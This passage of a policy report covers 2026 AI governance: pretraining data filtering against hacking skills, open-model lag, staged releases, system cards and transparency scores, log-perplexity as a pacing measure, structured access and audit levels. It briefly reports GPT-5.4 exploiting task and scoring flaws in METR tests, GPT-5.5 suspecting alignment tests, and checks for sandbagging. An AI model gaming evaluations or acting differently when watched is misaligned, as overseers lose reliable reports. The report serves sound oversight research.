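Later work has tried to make relearning harder. In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi went beyond filtering by regularly adjusting the model during training to make medical text *less* probable. With a model of 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text to restore the missing knowledge as after filtering alone. Medicine was a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and the model was tiny by current standards. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), however, the developer itself could train the missing material back in at reasonable cost, so it could publish a filtered model and keep a complete one on its servers for vetted biologists.

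Other evidence is less encouraging. OpenAI roughly halved several of the biology datasets for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect when they compared it with a similar model trained on the full datasets. Specialised biological models may also differ from language models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment with Evo 2, a genome model whose developers had excluded certain viruses from its training data. Fine-tuning it on the excluded genomes improved some of the abilities the developers had wanted to suppress.

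The largest public trial so far concerned hacking. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed security-related material from its training and kept the general programming tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of an attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported these results:

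| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% |

Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, which few developers have done. But the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, and a model that solves four out of five such tasks is still very good at hacking.

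Two things probably explain the small effect. First, O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, such as details of a virus, but writing an exploit depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Second, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a "post-trained version of Kimi K3", so Moonshot filtered only the later training and the model kept whatever K3 had already learned. The 81% score is also for the model as released, and someone who downloads it can add the security training back.

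### How far behind open models are

Kimi K3.1 Pro was the most capable open model in early December 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured its distance from the closed models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open model, he looked up the day its weights became public and then the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well:

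| Open model | Weights released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon's Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

By 3 December the gap for K3.1 Pro had grown to 93 days. K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the index, compared with 323 for Ergo, the best American open model, and 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model. Europe also has a large open model, the trillion-parameter Large 4, which the French company Mistral released in late October.

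Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research institute, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with secret ones. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not, so the secret ones are probably a better guide. The choice of tests matters even for old models. Raschka estimates that Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind in July 2024, but SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found that no open model matched GPT-4o until that December, seven months after OpenAI released it. All these figures leave out the stronger models that companies haven't released.

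The gap in hacking was wider for Kimi K3. British and American government testers gave it access to a simulated company network and counted how many steps of a long attack it completed. TechInformed reported an average of 17 steps, compared with 11 for the previous best open model and 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers judged that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if somebody directed it to and gave it access to the network. The Decoder reported that the British institute warned against complacency about the gap and described the hacking abilities of open models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

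The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights depends on how the model compares with the best one a criminal could already use without safeguards, which is usually another open model. If a closed model has offered some ability since September, publishing an equally able open model in November doesn't necessarily make the marginal risk small, because the closed model came with refusals, classifiers and a company that could ban its users.

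By Moonshot's figures, K3.1 Pro passes even this stricter test, because DeepSeek's open model scored higher. But DeepSeek could use the same argument next month to release a slightly higher-scoring model, and such increases add up, so Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well. The score of Moonshot's open models rose sharply between July and November, from 33.3% to 81%.

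Moonshot's stated principle doesn't prevent such increases. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company aims not to release weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It defends K3.1 Pro by saying that the model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This rule allows an open model to have any level of hacking ability that a closed model has already reached. China's government may eventually impose a stricter rule. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws. Such rules could affect open models if officials treat publishing weights as an export.

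The lag does give companies time. If they can spend several months using a closed model to find and fix flaws in their software before everyone has an equally good model, the later release does less damage.

### Delayed release and GLM-5.3

A developer can create some of this time by keeping a new model on its servers for a while before publishing the weights. Moonshot waited twelve days with K3.1 Pro, which is hardly enough to repair anything. Zhipu's release of GLM-5.3 is a better test because the company planned it in stages, citing the risk of misuse. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Zhipu then widened access and offered the model to customers through an interface, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations and preparations.

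The delay let the partners look for dangerous abilities while Zhipu could still cancel the release. It also let Zhipu watch how customers used the model and gave defenders a chance to find flaws in their own software before attackers had the weights. Researchers lost little, since most studies of a model's internals can wait a few months.

An experiment with the same model shows where a head start stops helping. Firefox's developers publish their code, so a repair to a security flaw can become visible before users receive the update. An attacker can work out the flaw from the repair and attack people who still have the old version. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that GLM-5.3 had developed attacks this way for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim.

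Delaying the release of GLM-5.3 by three months would have let defenders fix many old flaws. But programmers keep finding new ones, and each published fix gives attackers another opportunity until the update reaches users. No delay could remove the opportunities that arise after the release, though Firefox's developers could reduce them by shipping updates faster, whatever Zhipu does. A delay helps even less with biological threats, because human bodies can't be patched like software. The time would be useful only if governments and companies spent it on measures like screening orders for synthetic DNA or stockpiling vaccines.

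The chance to cancel is therefore the most valuable part of a delay, but only if the developer would use it. Tse and colleagues recommend suspending a release if a model crosses certain red lines, but the developer decides whether it has. Zhipu went ahead with GLM-5.3, and its weights were already public when Anthropic warned about the model's hacking abilities.

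## Model cards, system cards and risk reports

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their weights private, but they publish long documents about each major model. For most people, these documents are the only account of what the developer found before release. Because rivals read them too, a developer has a reason to leave things out.

### From model cards to risk reports

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish a *model card* with every trained model. The card would explain in a page or two what the model is for, what data its makers used and how well it works for different groups of people. One of their examples was a program that detects smiles in photographs. Breaking down its errors by age and sex showed that it wrongly labelled older men as smiling more often than it did other people. Anyone with the program and some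 photographs could check this result.

A language model's behaviour depends partly on the filters and instructions around it, so OpenAI called its safety document for GPT-4 a *system card*. System cards describe tests for dangerous abilities, attempts to defeat the safeguards and, often, the findings of outside testers. By 2026, some of Anthropic's system cards were more than 200 pages long.

In a *risk report*, the developer describes how its models might cause a catastrophe and argues that its precautions keep the risk low. Anthropic published an early one in 2025, on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work, and moved to company-wide reports in 2026. These can cover models that only employees use, which may never get a system card. But their argument rests largely on measures such as internal monitoring and security, so readers can check few of the facts, though they can look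 for gaps in the reasoning.

### What an outsider can check

OpenAI published its system card for o3 in April 2025, and researchers at Stanford later graded the company's disclosures about the model point by point.

Customers could check some of the card's figures. OpenAI reported that o3 gave wrong answers to 51% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI had published the questions, so anyone could put them to o3 and count the errors. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o3 made up answers 33% of the time, about twice as often as its predecessor, o1. Outsiders couldn't repeat that test because OpenAI had not published it. The figure is still easy to believe, because a company has little reason to invent a bad result, but a good result on an unpublished test deserves more doubt. Many tests for weapons knowledge are even harder to repeat, because developers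 run them on helpful-only models that customers can't use.

The o3 card contained very little about how OpenAI made the model. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* includes 29 questions about o3's training data and computation. OpenAI earned one point on these, for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it. It earned nothing for the size of its dataset, and GPT-4 had also scored zero on that question. The card mentioned "rigorous filtering" of the data, but the graders gave no credit because OpenAI didn't list the steps. Without them, it is hard to see how anyone could show the claim to be false.

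Outsiders can sometimes check only part of a finding because they can't see the model's raw reasoning. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or make it unlearn things. The model still answered almost every question correctly, so it didn't appear to be hiding its abilities. But when Apollo read the model's reasoning, it found clear signs in 52% of these runs that GPT-5.5 suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none in the control runs. A customer could repeat the questions but couldn't see that reasoning, so the result would look more reassuring than it is.

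### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford researchers apply the same grading to a whole industry. Their index has 100 questions, each worth one point, about how a company builds its model, what the model can do and what happens after release. To get the point for dataset size, for example, a company must give the amount of each type of data to one significant figure. The graders award points for disclosure, whatever it reveals, so a company can earn the point on the treatment of its data workers by saying that it doesn't know how they are treated.

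Companies' average transparency score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 the following year, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scored 13 companies, reported a fall to 40. Part of the fall may come from changes in the grading, since the researchers replaced some questions, made others stricter and added four companies. These changes probably don't explain all of the largest drops, which Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* gives as 60 to 31 for Meta and 55 to 18 for Mistral.

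IBM came first with 95. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. The researchers suspect that major companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. *Do know about the AI transparency index?*, a post on a site for programmers, points out that DeepSeek and Alibaba scored only 32 and 26 even though they release weights.

Companies tended to report the results of their capability and risk tests. They did worse at explaining their methods, involving outsiders and giving enough detail for others to repeat a test. They also rarely reported how many test questions had appeared in the training data. Such overlap can make a model look more capable than it is.

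The total score is a poor guide to safety, and the answers to individual questions are more useful. Disclosing the water used in training counts for as much as disclosing the size of the dataset, so a company could score well while saying little about the most dangerous things its model can do. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own reports, including OpenAI and Google. The researchers had to compile the reports for Anthropic and five others.

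### What a test report should contain

A score can mislead even when it is reported accurately. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that would take a human about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that in some runs the model had exploited a flaw in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate was about 6 hours.

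Test results also depend on how many tokens the model can use. In a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. A developer that tested only at the lower limit could publish an accurate score and still badly understate the danger.

OpenAI wants test reports to state:

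- the claim that the test is meant to support, such as what a model can do at its best or how well its safeguards work;
- what the tasks involve;
- the exact system tested, including its tools, its safeguards and the *harness*, the software that lets a model use tools and retry failed steps;
- the budget in tokens, time, attempts and money;
- what the testers did to draw out the model's best performance;
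- how they checked for cheating, refusals, leaked answers and deliberate underperformance.

OpenAI wrote this list for outside evaluators, but readers can also use it to judge OpenAI's own system cards. The list allows exceptions for security and confidentiality, and OpenAI leaves open how to test whether a model is *inclined* to do harm. The list also omits what score would have changed the company's decision, which METR could not find out about gpt-oss.

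STREAM, a reporting standard that Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025 for chemical and biological tests, would have developers disclose more of their reasoning. They would compare the model's scores with people's and explain how the results led to their conclusion about the danger. Readers can learn little from a score of 60% on a test of laboratory skills unless they know whether experts score 40% or 90%.

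### Measures of overall ability

Outsiders also want to know how fast the companies' best models are improving, and a single test is a poor guide because models soon answer nearly every question correctly. Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The method comes from school examinations. In its usual form, a model of ability θ passes a test of difficulty b with probability 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>), where a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting all the results together puts every model and test on one scale, even if no model took every test.

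Anthropic reported that its best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year, and that Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which puts it about five months ahead. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an outside analysis, used Anthropic's scores to argue that this might be the start of a faster trend. Outsiders can repeat this arithmetic but can't check the scores behind it. According to a set of notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic bases its scores on hundreds of mostly internal tests, and they aren't directly comparable with the ones Epoch publishes.

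In November 2026 OpenAI published a simpler measure, based on how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should track this for their models. He hoped they would agree on limits based partly on this measure, and not cross them until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". Over a long text of N tokens, the average negative log probability is L = −(1/N) Σ<sub>t</sub> ln p<sub>t</sub>, where p<sub>t</sub> is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. L is called the *log-perplexity* or the loss, and lower is better. The quantity e<sup>−L</sup>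 is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens.

OpenAI measured this on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. It tested each model after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning. These are some of the results, with the scores that Anthropic's capability index gives to the finished models:

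| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the right token | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | not given |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | not given |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 41% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.90 | 41% | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.90 | 41% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.88 | 42% | 137 |

According to overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

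The figures showed outsiders that pretraining loss had begun to fall faster, which they couldn't have learned from customer access. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A drop from 0.90 to 0.76 would have taken more than six years at the old rate but takes about eleven months at the new one.

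The cause is less clear. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), suggested that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the pace may not last. The measurement could also be flawed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions that OpenAI used only a small amount of text and changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4. If the same text is split into fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, so a model can score worse even if it is no less capable. Mowshowitz doubts that such problems explain the acceleration, and the change in tokens came too early to explain a break in 2026.

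### Kaplan's objections

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve and explained why he thought loss was a poor basis for a limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table shows how large those gains can be: GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same log-perplexity, but their capability scores differ by 22 points. A limit on log-perplexity alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

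Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the measure by changing their training to worsen the number without making the model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero. Because −ln 0 is infinite, the model's log-perplexity is also infinite, however capable the model is. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one, and would need to read the training code and data to look for it.

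His remaining worry is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

These objections mainly apply to using the number as a limit. They are weaker reasons not to publish it, and Kaplan himself supports publishing it. He would add a score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. That seems right, because each measure covers something the others miss. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that open models with the same log-perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best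 open models did overall, and log-perplexity alone would not show that improvement.

### What a competitor could learn

Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. They also contain hints about its schedule. gw guessed from the chart and public remarks that two of OpenAI's big pretraining efforts were five or six months apart. The most useful lesson for a competitor is probably that pretraining still yields gains, since every developer has to divide its computing power between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

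The chart doesn't show how OpenAI achieved the improvement. Raschka would have liked to see it plotted against the computation used in training, which would also have shown competitors how efficient OpenAI's methods are. Anthropic did disclose that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Competitors now know that a leading model can take less computation to train than many of them assumed. The disclosure also matters to legislators, because California's SB 53 uses the same number to define a frontier model.

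The commercial harm was therefore modest, and nobody could use a log-perplexity figure to make a weapon. Yet companies had treated such figures as too sensitive to share. A month before Kaplan's post, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the pace of Anthropic's research, because it might help other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). OpenAI's decision to publish made it harder for Anthropic to stay silent. Mowshowitz publicly called on Anthropic to follow, and four days later Kaplan did, "responding in kind".

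Outsiders can't verify either curve. OpenAI's test text is private, and customers can't use a model as it was before reinforcement learning. Only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, because each company measures loss on its own data.

### Public statements as a record

Critics of system cards and risk reports can fairly say that developers choose what goes into them. A developer can run twenty tests and describe twelve, and few readers would know. Defenders reply, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues did about reports on internal models, that a public statement at least creates a record that can embarrass the company later.

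A case from autumn 2026 supports the defenders. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Because the pledge was public and specific, Mowshowitz could compare the terms with it in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He welcomed the agreements but concluded that they fell short of the pledge.

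According to a critic's 2024 review of *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, the impression that the company had committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier" with a launch. Anthropic had never made a firm public promise about its part in the AI race, so when it released a leading model, people could only argue about what Amodei had meant.

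The same critic also inferred that the British government's testers had received only shallow access, reasoning that Anthropic would have described anything better in the model card. Google DeepMind, by comparison, had said that its testers could turn down the safety filters. This kind of inference works better as more companies publish, because omissions become easier to notice.

Mowshowitz could compare OpenAI's agreements with the pledge only because the company announced their terms. If the company's log-perplexity figures were wrong, the public would probably find out only if an employee spoke up or the company let an outsider check them.

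## Controlled use through structured access

A developer can let outsiders use a model without publishing its weights. Shevlane (2022) described this in *Structured access* as an alternative to open release. The developer can monitor, limit or end use of the model to prevent deliberate or accidental harm. It also has to stop users from getting around its restrictions by modifying or reproducing the model, though some still copy a model's abilities through ordinary accounts by training another model on its outputs (distillation).

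Auditing has a different purpose from structured access. An auditor checks what a developer says about itself, and may need documents and staff interviews as well as the model. A bank that uses a model to look for security flaws in its own software isn't checking the developer's claims. Contracted evaluators often work through an interface much like a customer's, but a company could give many people access to a model without allowing an audit.

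### How the controls work

For example, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives security professionals versions of Claude that refuse less. Individual applicants need a paid account and a passport or other photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Companies must give their registration number. These checks make it harder for a banned user to return under a new name.

Members also accept terms of use. They may work on their own organisation's systems, but need separate approval to work for clients. Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic records what members do, and its staff review activity that automated systems flag. Some organisations are exempt from this record-keeping, so Anthropic relies more on its checks of who they are.

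The higher tiers limit how many people in an organisation can use the model. They also require background checks, devices that the organisation controls and logins that resist phishing, because a thief who steals a vetted user's account gets that user's access. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

Developers also commonly limit the number of requests, which slows anyone trying to copy the model. Charnock and colleagues point out that this limit can leave an honest evaluator with too few answers for a statistically reliable result. Logging also disadvantages researchers, since a company that keeps their prompts can see what they are looking for before they publish.

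### Vetted users in 2026

Most of the vetting in 2026 concerned hacking. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, because the skills that help a defender find and fix a flaw also help a criminal exploit it. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking to release widely, and offered it to a small group of organisations through Project Glasswing. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) put the number at about 40, while SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) put it at about 50, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. SiliconANGLE also reported that the June expansion added companies in power, water, healthcare and communications.

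OpenAI admitted far more people to its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it expanded in April to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams (Tarre, *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*, 2026). Only the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions. OpenAI released its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, as a limited preview in May (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026).

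In October Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach. It merged Glasswing with a programme that had given vetted security teams less restricted versions of its other models, and created three tiers, all of which include Mythos:

| Tier | Who can apply | Work allowed | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | organisations and individuals | analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | no default limit | two days |
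| Red Team | organisations only | authorised break-ins, writing exploits | up to 75 | two weeks |
| Specialized | organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids | the highest-risk testing | up to 25 | none |

Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the Specialized tier. Existing Glasswing members move into that tier, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

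Claims Journal reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of the total are rated critical or high severity. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because it surveyed only some of its partners. The figures don't show how many of the flaws have been fixed, or how many the partners would have found with a weaker model. Still, even a small fraction of 129,000 would be a good reason to give defenders access before attackers have an equally capable open model.

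Approval for cybersecurity doesn't extend to biology. Anthropic's biology safeguards stay on in all three cyber tiers.

Companies sometimes restrict a whole release in this way. In late October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index while only selected users could try it, so most researchers couldn't study the top-ranked model. The forum post *Model access for third-parties* argues that employees of AI companies may increasingly have better models than outside safety researchers do, and that this is urgent because AI now does much of researchers' work, so those with weaker models would make slower progress on safety.

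### What researchers need beyond an ordinary account

Anthropic's tiers change which requests Claude will fulfill. That helps people who want to use Claude for security work, but people who want to study Claude itself may need other kinds of access.

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) draws on 66 AI safety papers and interviews with 12 researchers to identify what model access researchers need. Of the 37 papers from private companies, 26 studied models that the researchers had internal access to. Only one of the 18 university papers did, and ten relied on open models. None of the 19 papers on alignment (making a model behave as people intend) used an ordinary developer interface. Seven of the interviewees, all mainly at universities, said that access often decided whether they carried out a project.

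The table gives one research question for each of four kinds of access. Bucknall and Trager recommend the first three for trusted researchers, and Charnock and colleagues discuss the fourth.

| Access | A question that needs it | Risk or cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | Does rewording a harmful request bring the model closer to obeying, even if it still refuses? | easier copying and reverse-engineering |
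| Fine-tuning | If somebody trains a model to write friendlier emails, does it also start flattering people about their health? | users may train the safeguards away |
| A version that stays fixed | Does a bias that one team found in March appear when another team repeats the test in October? | computing power to keep old models running |
| A helpful-only version | Could the model teach a novice to grow a virus if somebody defeated its safeguards? | a dishonest recipient could use it to commit crimes |

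Researchers also need to know what they are testing. One author attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human ratings, then learned after publication that the company hadn't trained that model this way, which invalidated the explanation but not the observations.

The interviews took place in 2023, when open models couldn't do many of the things researchers wanted to study in GPT-4. That problem is much smaller now that researchers can download models like Kimi K3.1 Pro, but anyone who doubts what OpenAI says about GPT-6.2 Astra still has to test that model on OpenAI's terms.

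### A study that would embarrass the company

Suppose a university researcher suspects that a popular chatbot will coach a teenager through a dangerous crash diet if the teenager keeps asking after it first refuses. She can begin with an ordinary account, because many tests of a model's behaviour require only its outputs. She writes a program that poses as a fifteen-year-old and holds thousands of conversations. The company's rules probably forbid requests for such advice, and its monitoring software may not be able to distinguish her from someone who wants the advice.

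She has some reason to worry. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported that leading companies' terms prohibited independent tests for most of the sensitive flaws in their models. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing work in the public interest. Most of this evidence is anecdotal. It comes from the team's own circle, and they withheld most details to protect people's anonymity. It also leaves out anyone the rules deterred from testing at all, so it may understate the problem.

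They proposed that companies make two promises. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company would not sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws, even under American laws against hacking and bypassing copyright protections. The researchers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid other people's private data, and usually keep the details confidential for 90 days. Under a *technical safe harbour*, the company would try not to penalise their accounts, and would restore any it had suspended unfairly. It would also promise not to limit research for being "against the interests of our company".

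Criminals could call themselves researchers to gain protection. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what people do, so a criminal who never reports a flaw wouldn't qualify. This works well for lawsuits, which come afterwards, but less well for accounts, because a company that waits to see whether somebody reports a flaw may act too late to prevent harm. For accounts, they suggest that universities or non-profit organisations approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse.

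The proposal had a modest effect. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour, which had covered ordinary security research, to "academic model safety research", though it left the limits unclear. Meta and Anthropic also had safe harbours for security research, but they reserved the right to decide for themselves whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which gave little assurance to anyone whose findings would embarrass them. In March 2024 NTIA noted that several people and organisations had asked the government for a safe harbour for research into AI risks. That October, Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) was still urging companies to develop comprehensive safe harbours.

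A researcher who needs logits or a fixed version of the chatbot for the diet study has to apply to the company, which can therefore choose its own critics. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing somebody at OpenAI helped people get into its programmes. They also report that other applicants never heard back, which they say may partly reflect a backlog.

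Some proposals would have someone other than the company decide which researchers get access. Bucknall and Trager suggest a board that is independent of the company's own research, and Mozilla wants policymakers to create an independently run programme. Social media provides a precedent, as the University of Michigan has acted as an intermediary for researchers who want Meta's user data. But a company could agree to work with only a few friendly universities, or ignore a board that approved an unwelcome study. EU law goes further for the largest online platforms, requiring them to give researchers access to data.

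Access also depends on where a researcher works. The 150 organisations that joined Glasswing in June came from only 15 countries, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*. An in-house team that applies for Anthropic's Red Team tier needs proof such as a security certificate or a bug bounty programme that has paid outsiders for at least a year, which a small university is unlikely to have. Money and influence don't guarantee quick access either. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, reported that the US government's cyberdefence agency got full access only in June, two months after the model was unveiled.

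Anthropic has partial answers to this objection. Individuals and universities can apply for the Defense tier, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* offers $35 million in credits to groups that help volunteers secure open-source software. The strict requirements also make sense for a model that can break into a power grid, though not for the diet study, which concerns a chatbot that millions of people already use. A company could reasonably ask this researcher for proof of identity and a short description of the project, wherever she lives, and reserve background checks for people who want access to dangerous abilities. It could also subsidise her requests, since a PhD student told Bucknall and Trager that statistically significant results could be expensive to get.

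Suppose she was right and publishes her findings. The company can close her account, citing the thousands of forbidden requests she made. Something similar happened to the artist Reid Southen, one of the people behind the safe-harbour proposal. He helped to show that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem", and Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Its terms also threatened to pursue users who cost it money by knowingly infringing copyright.

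Structured access is safer than releasing the weights in large part because the company can cut people off quickly, so it can't promise never to suspend researchers. It could instead let an independent reviewer hear appeals within a few days, and restore the account if the researcher had kept to the rules. Mozilla recommends a fast track for such appeals.

The company might also leave her account alone, correct the chatbot's behaviour and announce that it can't reproduce her results. The correction would make teenagers safer, which matters most. But unless the company kept the old version available, no other team could check whether she had been right or how long the chatbot had been giving that advice.

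## How far into a model an auditor must see

The researcher in the diet study could test her suspicion with the chatbot's answers alone. Some claims are harder to check that way, such as a company's claim that its model has no hidden aims, or that it couldn't help a novice make a weapon even if somebody removed its safeguards. Companies are reluctant to show auditors more than a model's answers, so it is useful to know when deeper access would help. Researchers have run a fair number of experiments on this, and deeper access helped a lot in some and hardly at all in others.

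### Four kinds of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, took three terms from software testing and added a fourth, outside-the-box access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | the ability to send inputs and read outputs | run sets of test questions; try to defeat the safeguards with clever prompts |
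| Grey-box | some internals, such as logits or a few activations | measure how close the model came to a harmful answer |
| White-box | all the internals: weights, activations and gradients, with the ability to fine-tune | calculate which prompts will defeat the safeguards; look for hidden knowledge; retrain the model to bring out dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | training data, code, documents, internal test results, details of deployment | trace a fault to its cause; aim tests at whatever the company missed |

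Gradients are numbers that show how much a small change to an input or a weight would change the output. An auditor who has them can calculate which change to a prompt is most promising instead of guessing.

White-box access and outside-the-box access are independent of each other. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro has white-box access without the training data, while an auditor could read every document in a company's offices without having access to a model. Casper and colleagues also describe *de facto* white-box access, in which an auditor can run any analysis on the developer's servers but can't copy the weights.

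Researchers define the levels of access differently. Casper and colleagues exclude fine-tuning from grey-box access, whereas Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues count ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box. Brundage and colleagues include logits in a type of audit they call black-box. An auditor who reports "grey-box access" therefore tells readers very little without listing what it included. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should always disclose their access and methods.

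### Levels of access and levels of confidence

The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, but leaves open what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels to fill the gap:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
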